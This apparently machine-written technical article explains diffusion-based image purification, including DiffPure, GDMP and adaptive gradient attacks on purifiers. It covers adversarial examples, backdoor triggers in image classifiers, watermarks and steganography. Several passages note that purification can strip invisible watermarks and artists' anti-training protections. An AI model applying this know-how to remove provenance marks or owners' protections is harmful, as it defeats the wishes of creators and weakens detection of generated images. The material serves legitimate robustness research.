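# Purifying images by regenerating them with diffusion and inpainting models

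## What can be hidden in an image, and how a model redraws it

A digital image can carry information that viewers do not notice. Some of it misleads computer-vision systems, some records where the image came from, and some is a message for one recipient. Purification means passing an image through a generative model to remove such a signal while keeping the visible content. The model redraws either every pixel (full regeneration) or only selected regions (partial regeneration). Engineers purify images to protect classifiers from manipulated inputs, but others use purification to remove a watermark or an artist's protection against AI training. Whether it is a defence or an attack therefore depends on who added the signal and why.

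### The hidden signals

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixel values that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard illustration, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an addition no viewer would notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed that addition with one formula:

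η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and J the classifier's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the error, and the formula moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. For the panda, ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A perturbation is norm-bounded if its size stays under a fixed limit. The usual bound limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), often to 8/255 of the brightness range.

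Such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts its output by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", in which the classifier responds to a faint pattern that lines up with its weights, although much stronger patterns are present.

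An adversarial patch covers only a small region of an image, but the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount. The patch is therefore visible, and it also works as a printed object. One well-known sticker, placed beside a banana, made a classifier label the image as a toaster. A backdoor trigger can look similar, but it works only if the attacker has already tampered with the model. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, and the trained model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever there is a yellow sticky note on it.

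An image can hide a watermark or a secret message for a decoder to read. An invisible watermark marks an image's origin. For example, a company that runs an image generator can embed a string of bits in every picture it produces and later use a detector to recognise them. In steganography, the hidden information, or payload, is a secret message. In the field's vocabulary, a sender hides a secret in a harmless-looking cover to produce a container. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (Robinette, Moyer and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a dog that contains a malware program. The oldest digital technique overwrites the least significant bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Newer techniques train one neural network to hide the secret and another to reveal it, and can fit a whole second image inside the first.

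Protective perturbations are adversarial perturbations that the owner of an image adds to it. DreamBooth fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a few photographs of a person so that the model can draw that person in new scenes. Tools such as Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak alter the photographs to disrupt this training. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) tests several purifiers on portraits protected in this way. In this setting, the person using the purifier wants to get around the owner's wishes.

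### How a diffusion model draws

Most current purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to make images by learning to remove noise. The version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, described is still the easiest to follow. It starts by spoiling a clean image x. Scale the pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, draw a random number for each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call that noise e, and mix the two:

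x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · e

The step number t runs from 0 to 1,000. As it rises, α_t falls from 1 to almost 0, and x_t goes from the clean image to pure noise. Each step s adds noise of variance β_s, which grows from 0.0001 to 0.02, and α_t is the product of 1 − β_s over all steps up to t. After 100 steps, α_t is about 0.90, so the picture keeps 95% of its original contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise level t* is the step number divided by 1,000, here 0.1.

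Training repeats one exercise. Pick an image, a step t and some noise e at random, compute x_t, give the network x_t and t, and ask it for e. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction e_θ:

L = average of ‖e − e_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The network cannot recover e exactly, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same x_t. *An explicit formulation of the learned noise predictor* (2025) shows formally that the prediction with the smallest squared error is the expected value of the noise, given the noisy image. Subtracting this prediction from x_t therefore gives an average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by how probable each is.

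At high noise that average is a blur, so the sampler moves in small steps. At each one the network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts a fraction of it, and then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − α_t) · e_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z

where z is new random noise and σ_t sets its strength. To generate a picture from nothing, the loop begins with pure noise at t = 1,000. To purify one, it begins with the given image after noising to level t*. The fresh noise means that two runs on the same image give slightly different results. A thousand network evaluations per image is slow, and Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, cut the time by a factor of 10 to 50 with a sampler, DDIM, that takes fewer steps and can run without the added randomness.

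Ho and colleagues' model works directly on pixels. Many large image generators instead work in a compressed space, following *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder network turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent), the diffusion model adds noise to the latent and removes it, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Early versions of Stable Diffusion shrink each side of the image by a factor of eight and keep four numbers per grid cell, so a 512 × 512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

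Encoding and decoding an image discards fine detail even before any noise is added. Rombach and colleagues warn that this can become a bottleneck for tasks that need pixel-exact accuracy, and *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) treats the autoencoder's reconstruction quality as an upper limit on what a latent model can achieve. The same paper found that using more numbers per cell raises this limit considerably. A purifier with such an autoencoder keeps more of the image's real detail, but presumably also more of any hidden signal.

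Newer systems also change the generator. FLUX.1, a family of open models, uses a transformer and flow matching, as Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) describe in *TGIF2*. The network predicts a direction between noise and image instead of predicting the noise. Purification still moves the image part of the way towards noise and then back.

### Inpainting

Partial regeneration relies on inpainting, which fills a masked region with new content that fits the unmasked surroundings. The mask M is a map with 1 for every pixel to regenerate and 0 elsewhere. *InverFill* (2026) writes the result as

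I = I_known ⊙ (1 − M) + I_new ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The difficulty lies in making I_new agree with its surroundings. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, got an ordinary diffusion model to do this without any extra training. The masked region starts as pure noise. At every step the method takes the known pixels from the original image, noises them to the current level with the formula above, sets them around the half-finished region, and lets the network denoise the whole picture by one step. The known pixels steer the new ones in this way from start to finish.

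In its plain form, the method matched texture but not meaning. If part of a dog was missing from a picture, it filled the gap with fur, whatever belonged there. Lugmayr and colleagues fixed this by adding noise again after a denoising step and repeating the step, which gives the model more chances to match the filled area to the rest of the image. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions. Other inpainting models are trained for the task, and typically take the mask, the masked image and the noise as one joined input, as *MFGDiffusion* (2025) explains.

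Latent models make masks less exact because the mask has to shrink with the image, usually by a factor of eight, and the cells of the latent grid do not correspond neatly to patches of pixels. Bradbury and Zhong (2025) measured this for the FLUX autoencoder in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*. Even without its attention layer, which connects all positions in the image, each latent cell draws on a 217-pixel window, and changing one cell can affect a region 536 pixels wide after decoding. Blending old and new latents under a shrunken mask therefore produces halos at the edges and colour shifts far away from them. If the software encodes the image before blanking out the masked region, cells outside the mask also retain some information from inside it, and a trace of a masked-out trigger could in principle survive there.

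Inpainting can change an image outside the mask, so a common remedy is to keep only the new region and splice it into the original. Mareen and colleagues distinguish these spliced images from fully regenerated ones, where the user keeps the model's entire output. In one of their examples, an edit that added skis also slightly changed a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard, which were outside the mask. Splicing leaves a watermark outside the mask intact, whereas keeping the full output purifies the whole image, whether or not the user intends it. The group's earlier experiments found that full regeneration destroys the traces that forensic tools use to locate an edit.

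### Why redrawing removes a signal, and honest detail with it

A perturbation of 8/255 shifts each value in an image by about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation more than five times as large. The noisy image is then compatible with many noise-free images, most of them without the perturbation, and the network's prediction is an average of these images weighted by their probability. Photographs with a pattern tuned to one particular classifier are practically absent from the training data, so the denoiser replaces the perturbation with the texture of ordinary photographs.

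Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise has, on average, no overlap with any fixed pattern, so adding noise alone does not cancel a perturbation. Someone who had the exact pattern could in principle still detect it in the noisy image by adding up tiny correlations over hundreds of thousands of values. Removal therefore depends on the denoiser never having learned the pattern, which is a weaker guarantee than erasure. A signal can survive if it resembles normal image content or sits in coarse shapes that the noise does not hide. A patch, for example, is still plainly visible at a low noise level, so the model redraws it like any other object. Inpainting handles patches better because a properly masked region contributes nothing to the result, but someone has to find the region first.

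Regenerating an image also damages its real detail, for the same reason. Ho and colleagues found that most of the information their model needs to encode an image exactly describes detail that people cannot perceive. That detail has a lot of room for hidden signals, but it also includes film grain and the exact texture of skin or fabric. Nothing in the noisy image shows which details were planted and which are real. Small print and distant faces are at risk too, because the model replaces what the noise has covered with something plausible, which may be wrong.

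Raising t* removes more of both. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) varied the noising from 30 to 300 steps out of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. As the noise increased, a classifier's accuracy on unattacked images fell steadily, while its accuracy on attacked images rose at first.

### Measuring fidelity and removal

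The simplest measure of fidelity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It compares the mean squared error between two images with the largest possible pixel value:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

If every pixel is off by 8/255 of the range, the mean squared error is (8/255)² and the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/8), or about 30 dB. Halving the pixel error adds 6 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and is 1 for identical images. LPIPS measures the distance between the features that a trained network, often AlexNet, extracts from the two images, so lower is better.

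These measures can disagree. In a test of fourfold upscaling, Rombach and colleagues compared their latent model with a simple regression network. The regression network scored better on PSNR (27.9 dB against 24.4) and SSIM (0.80 against 0.69), but its images were much less realistic by FID, which measures how closely the statistics of a set of generated images match those of real ones. PSNR and SSIM give blurry images higher scores than sharp ones whose details are slightly out of place. A purifier with a high PSNR may therefore have smoothed the image, and one with a good LPIPS may have added realistic details that weren't in the original, such as a beard.

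When purified images go to a classifier, its accuracy matters more than how the images look. The loss in clean accuracy is the drop in accuracy on unattacked images. A classifier that goes from 95% to 90% when a purifier is added loses five percentage points. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one. It is always measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

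For watermarks, bit accuracy is the share of embedded bits that the decoder reads correctly, and guessing gives 50%. A detector usually turns the match into a p-value, the probability that an image without the watermark would match at least as well by chance. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. If a decoder reads 24 bits of a 32-bit watermark correctly, the bit accuracy is 75% and the message is garbled, but the p-value is about 0.0035. That is low enough for a detector set to allow one false alarm in a hundred to flag the image, but not for one set to allow one in a million. Claims that a watermark has been removed should therefore state the detection threshold.

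Payload recovery measures whether the recipient can still extract a hidden message. Robinette and colleagues score it with the normalised correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They call an image sanitised if it correlates at 0.95 or more with the original cover and the extracted secret correlates at 0.30 or less with the true one. The 0.30 cut-off suits hidden pictures but is probably stricter than necessary for a hidden program, because a few wrong bits can break the file.

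### Who is attacking, and with what

A result means little unless we know what the attacker knew. A grey-box attacker knows the model under attack but not the purifier in front of it, so they design the signal as if the purifier did not exist. An adaptive attacker also knows the purifier and designs the signal to survive it. Security papers often call this the white-box setting when the attacker has every weight of both models, though not the random numbers the purifier will draw. With watermarks, the person using the purifier is the attacker, and the watermark's designer is the one who might adapt.

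Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to build a norm-bounded perturbation. It repeats the one-step formula from the panda example with smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. Whenever a step takes the image outside the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended with very similar errors. They argued from this that an attack relying only on gradients is unlikely to do much better.

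A purifier disrupts PGD in two ways, and attackers have a known method for overcoming each. First, the purifier is random, so the gradient from one run may not fit the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random runs, so the attack targets the defence's average behaviour. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for physical objects, where viewpoint and lighting vary randomly. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

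The other obstacle is a defence step with no usable gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simple function when computing the gradient backwards. For a purifier, the substitute can be as simple as "output equals input", because a purified image is supposed to look like the original. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many attack steps.

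The purifiers that came before diffusion did poorly against these techniques. PixelDefend redrew images pixel by pixel, Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network, and later methods used energy-based or score-based models, which repeatedly adjust an image to make it more probable. In Athalye and colleagues' 2018 tests, accuracy under attack fell to 9% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 and to 55% for Defense-GAN on MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) blamed such weaknesses largely on the generators of the time and built a purifier, DiffPure, on a diffusion model.

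## DiffPure: redrawing the whole image before a classifier sees it

DiffPure defends image classifiers by regenerating every incoming image in full. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, uses a pre-trained diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. Nie and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to adversarial training, then the standard defence, which trains a classifier on attacked images. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. DiffPure doesn't change the classifier, and its diffusion model is trained only on ordinary images, so the same model can protect many classifiers without any assumptions about the attack.

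Before DiffPure, *SDEdit* (2021) had used partial noising and denoising to edit images. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Blau and colleagues developed a very similar purifier at the same time as Nie's group.

### From attacked image to label

DiffPure treats the noise level t as a continuous quantity between 0 and 1, following *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). A function β(t) sets how fast noise enters the image. In the standard schedule, given in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), β rises linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. Dividing this schedule into 1,000 steps gives the one used by Ho and colleagues.

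The purifier first noises the attacked image to the chosen level t* with the same mixing formula as before, except that α is now a continuous function:

α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

The purifier then solves a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that drifts in a definite direction while random shocks push it about. Time runs backwards from t* to 0:

dx = −½β(t) · [x + 2s_θ(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

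The shocks are dw. The function s_θ is the score, the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable fastest. It holds the same information as the noise prediction e_θ, since s_θ = −e_θ / √(1 − α). A computer solves the equation in short steps of length h, and each step changes the image as follows:

x ← x + ½β(t)h · [x + 2s_θ(x, t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

Inside the bracket, the x term restores the contrast that noising took away, and the score term removes noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise z. Nie and colleagues used h = 0.001, so purification from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps with one network evaluation each. Making the steps ten times shorter hardly changed the robust accuracy.

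Finally, the classifier labels the purified image. The same input can receive different labels on different runs.

### Why the best noise level lies in between

Nie and colleagues supported the method with two theorems. One concerns whole collections of images. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. The theorem is

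∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) / ∂t ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. In words, every addition of noise makes the clean and attacked collections harder to tell apart. The proof shows that the divergence falls at a rate of ½β(t) times the Fisher divergence, an average squared difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A squared difference cannot be negative, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot rise.

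The proof also applies to images that have not been attacked. Adding noise makes photographs of cats harder to tell from photographs of dogs, so t* cannot simply be as large as possible.

The other theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. If η is the perturbation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖η‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

Here γ(t*) is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, so it grows with the noise level. For an image with d values, C_δ equals √(2d + 4√(d ln(1/δ)) + 4 ln(1/δ)). The theorem also assumes that the score has a norm of at most C_s/2. The three terms on the right come respectively from the attacker's perturbation, the random noise from both directions of the process, and the changes that the denoiser makes. At t* = 0, only the perturbation term remains.

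Together the theorems imply that more noise brings attacked images closer to clean ones as a group, but each image can drift further from its original. Accuracy under attack should therefore rise with t* at first, then fall once the purifier starts to lose the content that determines the label. Nie and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, while accuracy on clean images fell throughout as t* increased. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.1 for norm-bounded perturbations and about 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the image instead of recolouring its pixels.

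The theorems do not show where the peak is. The distance bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing, and it is loose elsewhere. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, with δ = 0.05 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the random-noise term alone is about 27, while the largest possible 8/255 perturbation has a length of about 3.5. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured actual distances equivalent to about 7 on this scale.

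### What the noise hides and what it leaves

At t* = 0.1, the integral of β is 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095, so α = e^(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. An 8/255 perturbation measures 0.059 after the loss of contrast, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation at each pixel.

The perturbation is much easier to detect if a detector can add up the evidence from all the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose the detector has the clean image and knows whether the attacker raised or lowered each value. It subtracts the clean image at the reduced contrast, flips the sign of the difference wherever the attacker lowered the value, and adds up the results. The perturbation contributes 3,072 × 0.059, or about 182, to the total. The noise mostly cancels out, and its total has a standard deviation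 of √3,072 × 0.32, or about 18. The perturbation therefore puts the total about ten standard deviations above zero, which is far too much to be chance.

Detection is even easier in larger images. For a 256 × 256 colour image with a 4/255 perturbation, the same calculation at t* = 0.15 gives about 27 standard deviations. Reducing the CIFAR-10 perturbation to one standard deviation would require a t* of about 0.5, which would leave the image with only 28% of its contrast.

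At the noise levels DiffPure uses, the noise hides the perturbation from an ordinary denoiser but does not erase it. Most of the removal happens during denoising. Liu and Wei measured this by purifying slightly different versions of an image with the same random numbers and comparing the results. By the formula above, noising to t* = 0.1 leaves about 95% of the difference between two versions, but after denoising only 23% remained on average. At that rate, an 8/255 perturbation shrinks to about the size of a 2/255 one.

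They attribute this to the score pulling neighbouring images together in directions in which natural images hardly vary. Differences typical of natural images mostly survive. An attacker would therefore have a better chance of getting a perturbation through if it looked like normal variation between photographs.

Purification does not restore the original image, though the result may look the same to the eye. Nie and colleagues observed that their purified images matched the clean ones, but Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals. The distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and SSIM fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Most of this change came from random redrawing. The choice of random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized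 Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often smooth or redirect it.

This makes the theorem about distributions a weaker explanation of DiffPure's success, though the theorem still holds. Liu and Wei confirmed that purification brings attacked images as a group closer to clean ones, as measured by FID. But across samplers and noise levels, a better FID did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy. How strongly the purifier shrank small differences predicted robust accuracy much better.

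### The 2022 results

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure reached 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. A year later, Lee and Kim reduced the robust accuracy to 46.84% with a stronger attack. The other robust accuracies from 2022 are suspect for the same reason and are now mainly of historical interest.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 randomly chosen test images with AutoAttack, a package of several attacks run with standard settings. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, scored 65.24%. DiffPure therefore seemed to beat adversarial training, the standard defence, without any retraining. It lowered accuracy on clean images by about six percentage points, assuming an unprotected classifier of this design scores 95.10%, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) report in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial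 Purification*.

ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. With DiffPure at t* = 0.15, three classifiers had clean accuracy of 67.79% to 73.63% and robust accuracy of 40.93% to 44.39% against perturbations of up to 4/255. The best adversarially trained version of each classifier had robust accuracy of 35.50% to 39.25%.

The advantage was clearest against kinds of attack that the defence had not prepared for. The table gives Nie and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, with DiffPure at t* = 0.125. The ℓ₂ attack limits the perturbation's total length instead of the change at each pixel.

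| Defence | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ₂ attack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ₂ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

Each trained defence did best against the attack it was trained on and much worse against at least one of the others. DiffPure's exact scores are now doubtful, but its more even protection is consistent with a purifier not trained against any particular attack.

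The best noise level also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. On CelebA-HQ, a set of large face photographs, a glasses classifier still had 93.77% clean accuracy and 90.63% robust accuracy at t* = 0.5. For a smile classifier, which has a subtler task, the corresponding figures were 87.62% and 59.12%. These tests used BPDA with EOT, an attack that is fairly weak against diffusion purifiers.

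DiffPure did best against grey-box attackers. When Nie and colleagues built perturbations against the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, the classifier got every image wrong without DiffPure and 89.58% right with it. Accuracy with DiffPure was about the same on clean images, so nearly all the remaining errors came from the purifier's redrawing and the classifier's ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, accuracy with DiffPure was 67.01%, again close to the clean accuracy.

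An attacker who knows about DiffPure needs a gradient through all of its denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and uses the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps. But the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver, which proved to be a weak point of the evaluation.

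### How much of the protection is randomness

In an ablation, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse equation with a deterministic one:

dx = −½β(t) · [x + s_θ(x, t)] dt

This version has no shocks and only half the score term, but in theory it produces the same distribution of images at each noise level. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, while robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. The denoising was now deterministic, but the noise that DiffPure adds at the beginning was still random. Nie and colleagues suggested that a defence with less randomness is easier to target. They also tried drawing t* at random from a narrow range around 0.1, and robust accuracy changed by less than two points either way.

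The method needs some randomness. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) point out in *Purify++* that if both the noising and the denoising follow the deterministic equation, the purifier returns exactly the image it received, including the perturbation.

However, the 31-point drop probably overstates how much random denoising helps. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, robust accuracy at t* = 0.1 was 44.77% with random denoising and 37.15% with a deterministic sampler. At t* = 0.2, the deterministic sampler did slightly better, with 51.29% compared to 50.43%. A large part of the original gap may have come from using an attack that was too weak against random denoising.

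Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, isolated the effect of randomness by telling the attacker which random numbers the purifier would draw. With deterministic denoising, an attacker who knew the initial noise could defeat almost all the protection. With random denoising, much of the protection remained until the attacker also knew the random numbers used in denoising. The researchers concluded that such purifiers mostly avoid the most effective attack direction by chance, and that they can be weak at removing perturbations.

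Liu and Wei did a similar test and were less pessimistic. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random numbers. They regard the remaining 23.7% as real protection because it persists even when randomness no longer hinders the attacker. They also predicted it fairly well without running an attack, getting 26.0% from only how much the purifier shrinks small differences and how large a perturbation the classifier can tolerate on each image.

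The 23.7% figure suggests that DiffPure's measured robustness comes more from its unpredictability than from removing the adversarial perturbation. It doesn't predict how DiffPure would perform in use, because real attackers seldom know the purifier's random numbers in advance. But an attacker who can submit the same image many times may need purification to fail only once.

### Guiding the result back towards the input

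A system that uses DiffPure has to purify every image because it does not detect which ones carry an attack. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, found that purifying clean ImageNet photographs at t* = 0.15 reduced average accuracy by 8.62% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and by 5.60% and 6.79% for two transformer-based classifiers. Accuracy also understates the loss of detail. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) observes that DiffPure and similar purifiers alter image details considerably, and that researchers overlook this because they choose the settings by accuracy.

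Wang and colleagues made the first attempt to limit this damage, in the same month that DiffPure appeared. Their method, GDMP (guided diffusion model for purification), uses the attacked image as a guide. The perturbation is small, so the attacked image is a good indication of where the clean one lies. At each denoising step, GDMP noises the input to the current level and pulls the half-finished image towards it. In symbols, it shifts the mean of the next step from μ to

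μ − s_t σ_t² · ∇D(x_t, x_t^adv)

where x_t is the half-finished image, x_t^adv is the noised input, and D is their distance, either mean squared error or negative SSIM. The factor s_t sets the strength of the pull. If it is too strong, GDMP copies the perturbation back into the image, so Wang and colleagues tied it to the noise level:

s_t = a · 3√(1 − α_t) / (ε√α_t)

ε is the largest change the attacker may make to a pixel value, and a is a constant the user tunes. The fraction is the range of the noise, taken as three standard deviations, divided by the largest perturbation at that step. The pull is strong while noise covers the perturbation and weakens as the noise is removed. On the standard schedule, it is about 2.6 times as strong at step 100 as at step 36.

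GDMP also replaces one long purification with several short ones, so that a later run can remove what an earlier one missed. Against grey-box attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used four runs of 36 steps. They reported 93.5% clean accuracy and 90.10% accuracy under attack with SSIM guidance; the latter fell to 88.74% without guidance. Most of the robustness in this setting evidently came from the repeated purification, although guidance helped more at higher noise levels.

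The scheme's weakness is that the attacker supplies the image used as the guide. In Lee and Kim's adaptive tests, SSIM guidance raised GDMP's clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but reduced its robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%. Guidance by mean squared error had smaller effects, giving 89.96% clean and 24.06% robust accuracy. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore switches the guidance off when it tests GDMP against adaptive attacks. Guidance makes sense if the attacker is unaware of the purifier, but otherwise it adds a few points of clean accuracy and greatly reduces robust accuracy.

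### Time and colour

Nie and colleagues acknowledged two major limitations of DiffPure. The first is that it is slow. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet photograph took 17.14 seconds at t* = 0.15. The time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure unsuitable for real-time use. Wang and colleagues conceded that GDMP was also slow.

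Much of this time was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of steps from 100 to 25 with a simple solver, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.32% to 88.04% in their test. When the same model generated pictures from pure noise, the reduction made FID about five times worse. A purifier starts from a lightly noised photograph, which probably leaves less room for errors to build up.

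According to Nie and colleagues, the other limitation is that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. The arithmetic in the worked example suggests one reason. Suppose an attacker raises the red value of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. Averaged over 1,024 pixels, the noise at t* = 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the red shift is still 0.059. The noise therefore does not hide the tint, and the denoiser is unlikely to remove it because ordinary photographs come in many tints.

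## Attacks designed with the purifier in mind

Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Their attack relied on poor estimates of how changing each input pixel would affect the classifier's error after purification. Later researchers used better attacks with perturbations of the same size and measured roughly 40% to 48%. Attacks that change shades smoothly, with a limit on perceptual difference instead of on the change to each pixel, reduce robust accuracy to nearly zero.

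### Getting a gradient through the purifier

At t* = 0.1, DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps, and each step runs a network with tens of layers. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, describe what this means for an attacker. The gradient has to pass back through thousands of layers, where it can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. It also changes from run to run, because the purifier draws new noise each time. And it takes a great deal of memory, because of how the chain rule works:

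∂L/∂x_{t+1} = ∂L/∂x_t · ∂x_t/∂x_{t+1}

L is the classifier's error and x_t is the half-denoised image at step t. The attacker multiplies by one such factor per step, working back from the finished image to the input. Ordinary software stores every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

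The way around this that takes the least compute is BPDA with "output equals input" as the stand-in for the purifier. It works well when the purifier hardly changes a clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that this is roughly true of blurring filters and JPEG compression, while diffusion purifiers make structured changes of their own to clean images. Using this stand-in also means assuming that every change to the input reaches the classifier at full strength, but Liu and Wei found that only 23% of a small difference survives DiffPure.

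The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, is exact in theory, but its numerical solver introduces errors into the gradient. Lee and Kim showed that these errors can make a defence look stronger than it is, using SODEF, a defence that is itself built on a differential equation. The classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. With SODEF added, it had 57.76% against an attack using the adjoint method but only 49.28% against one using direct gradients, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

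Lee and Kim proposed attacking diffusion purifiers through a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which can give a similar result with five steps instead of 100. The attacker computes gradients through the surrogate, which fits in memory, and uses the resulting perturbation against the full purifier.

Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image after each denoising step, which takes little space. On the backward pass, they recompute one step from its saved image, differentiate it, discard the intermediate results and move to the next. Memory use then hardly depends on the number of steps, but checkpointing takes longer because the attacker has to run every step twice. Kang and colleagues were the first to use the technique against diffusion purifiers.

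Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested all four approaches on DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using PGD with 20 EOT samples and perturbations of up to 8/255, then judged each finished image by its average result over 50 new purifications.

| Gradient | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes per image |
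|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 93.72% | 86.08% | not given |
| Adjoint method | 93.33% | 91.67% | 23 |
| Surrogate process | 87.06% | 50.59% | 4 |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 93.33% | 41.76% | 18 |

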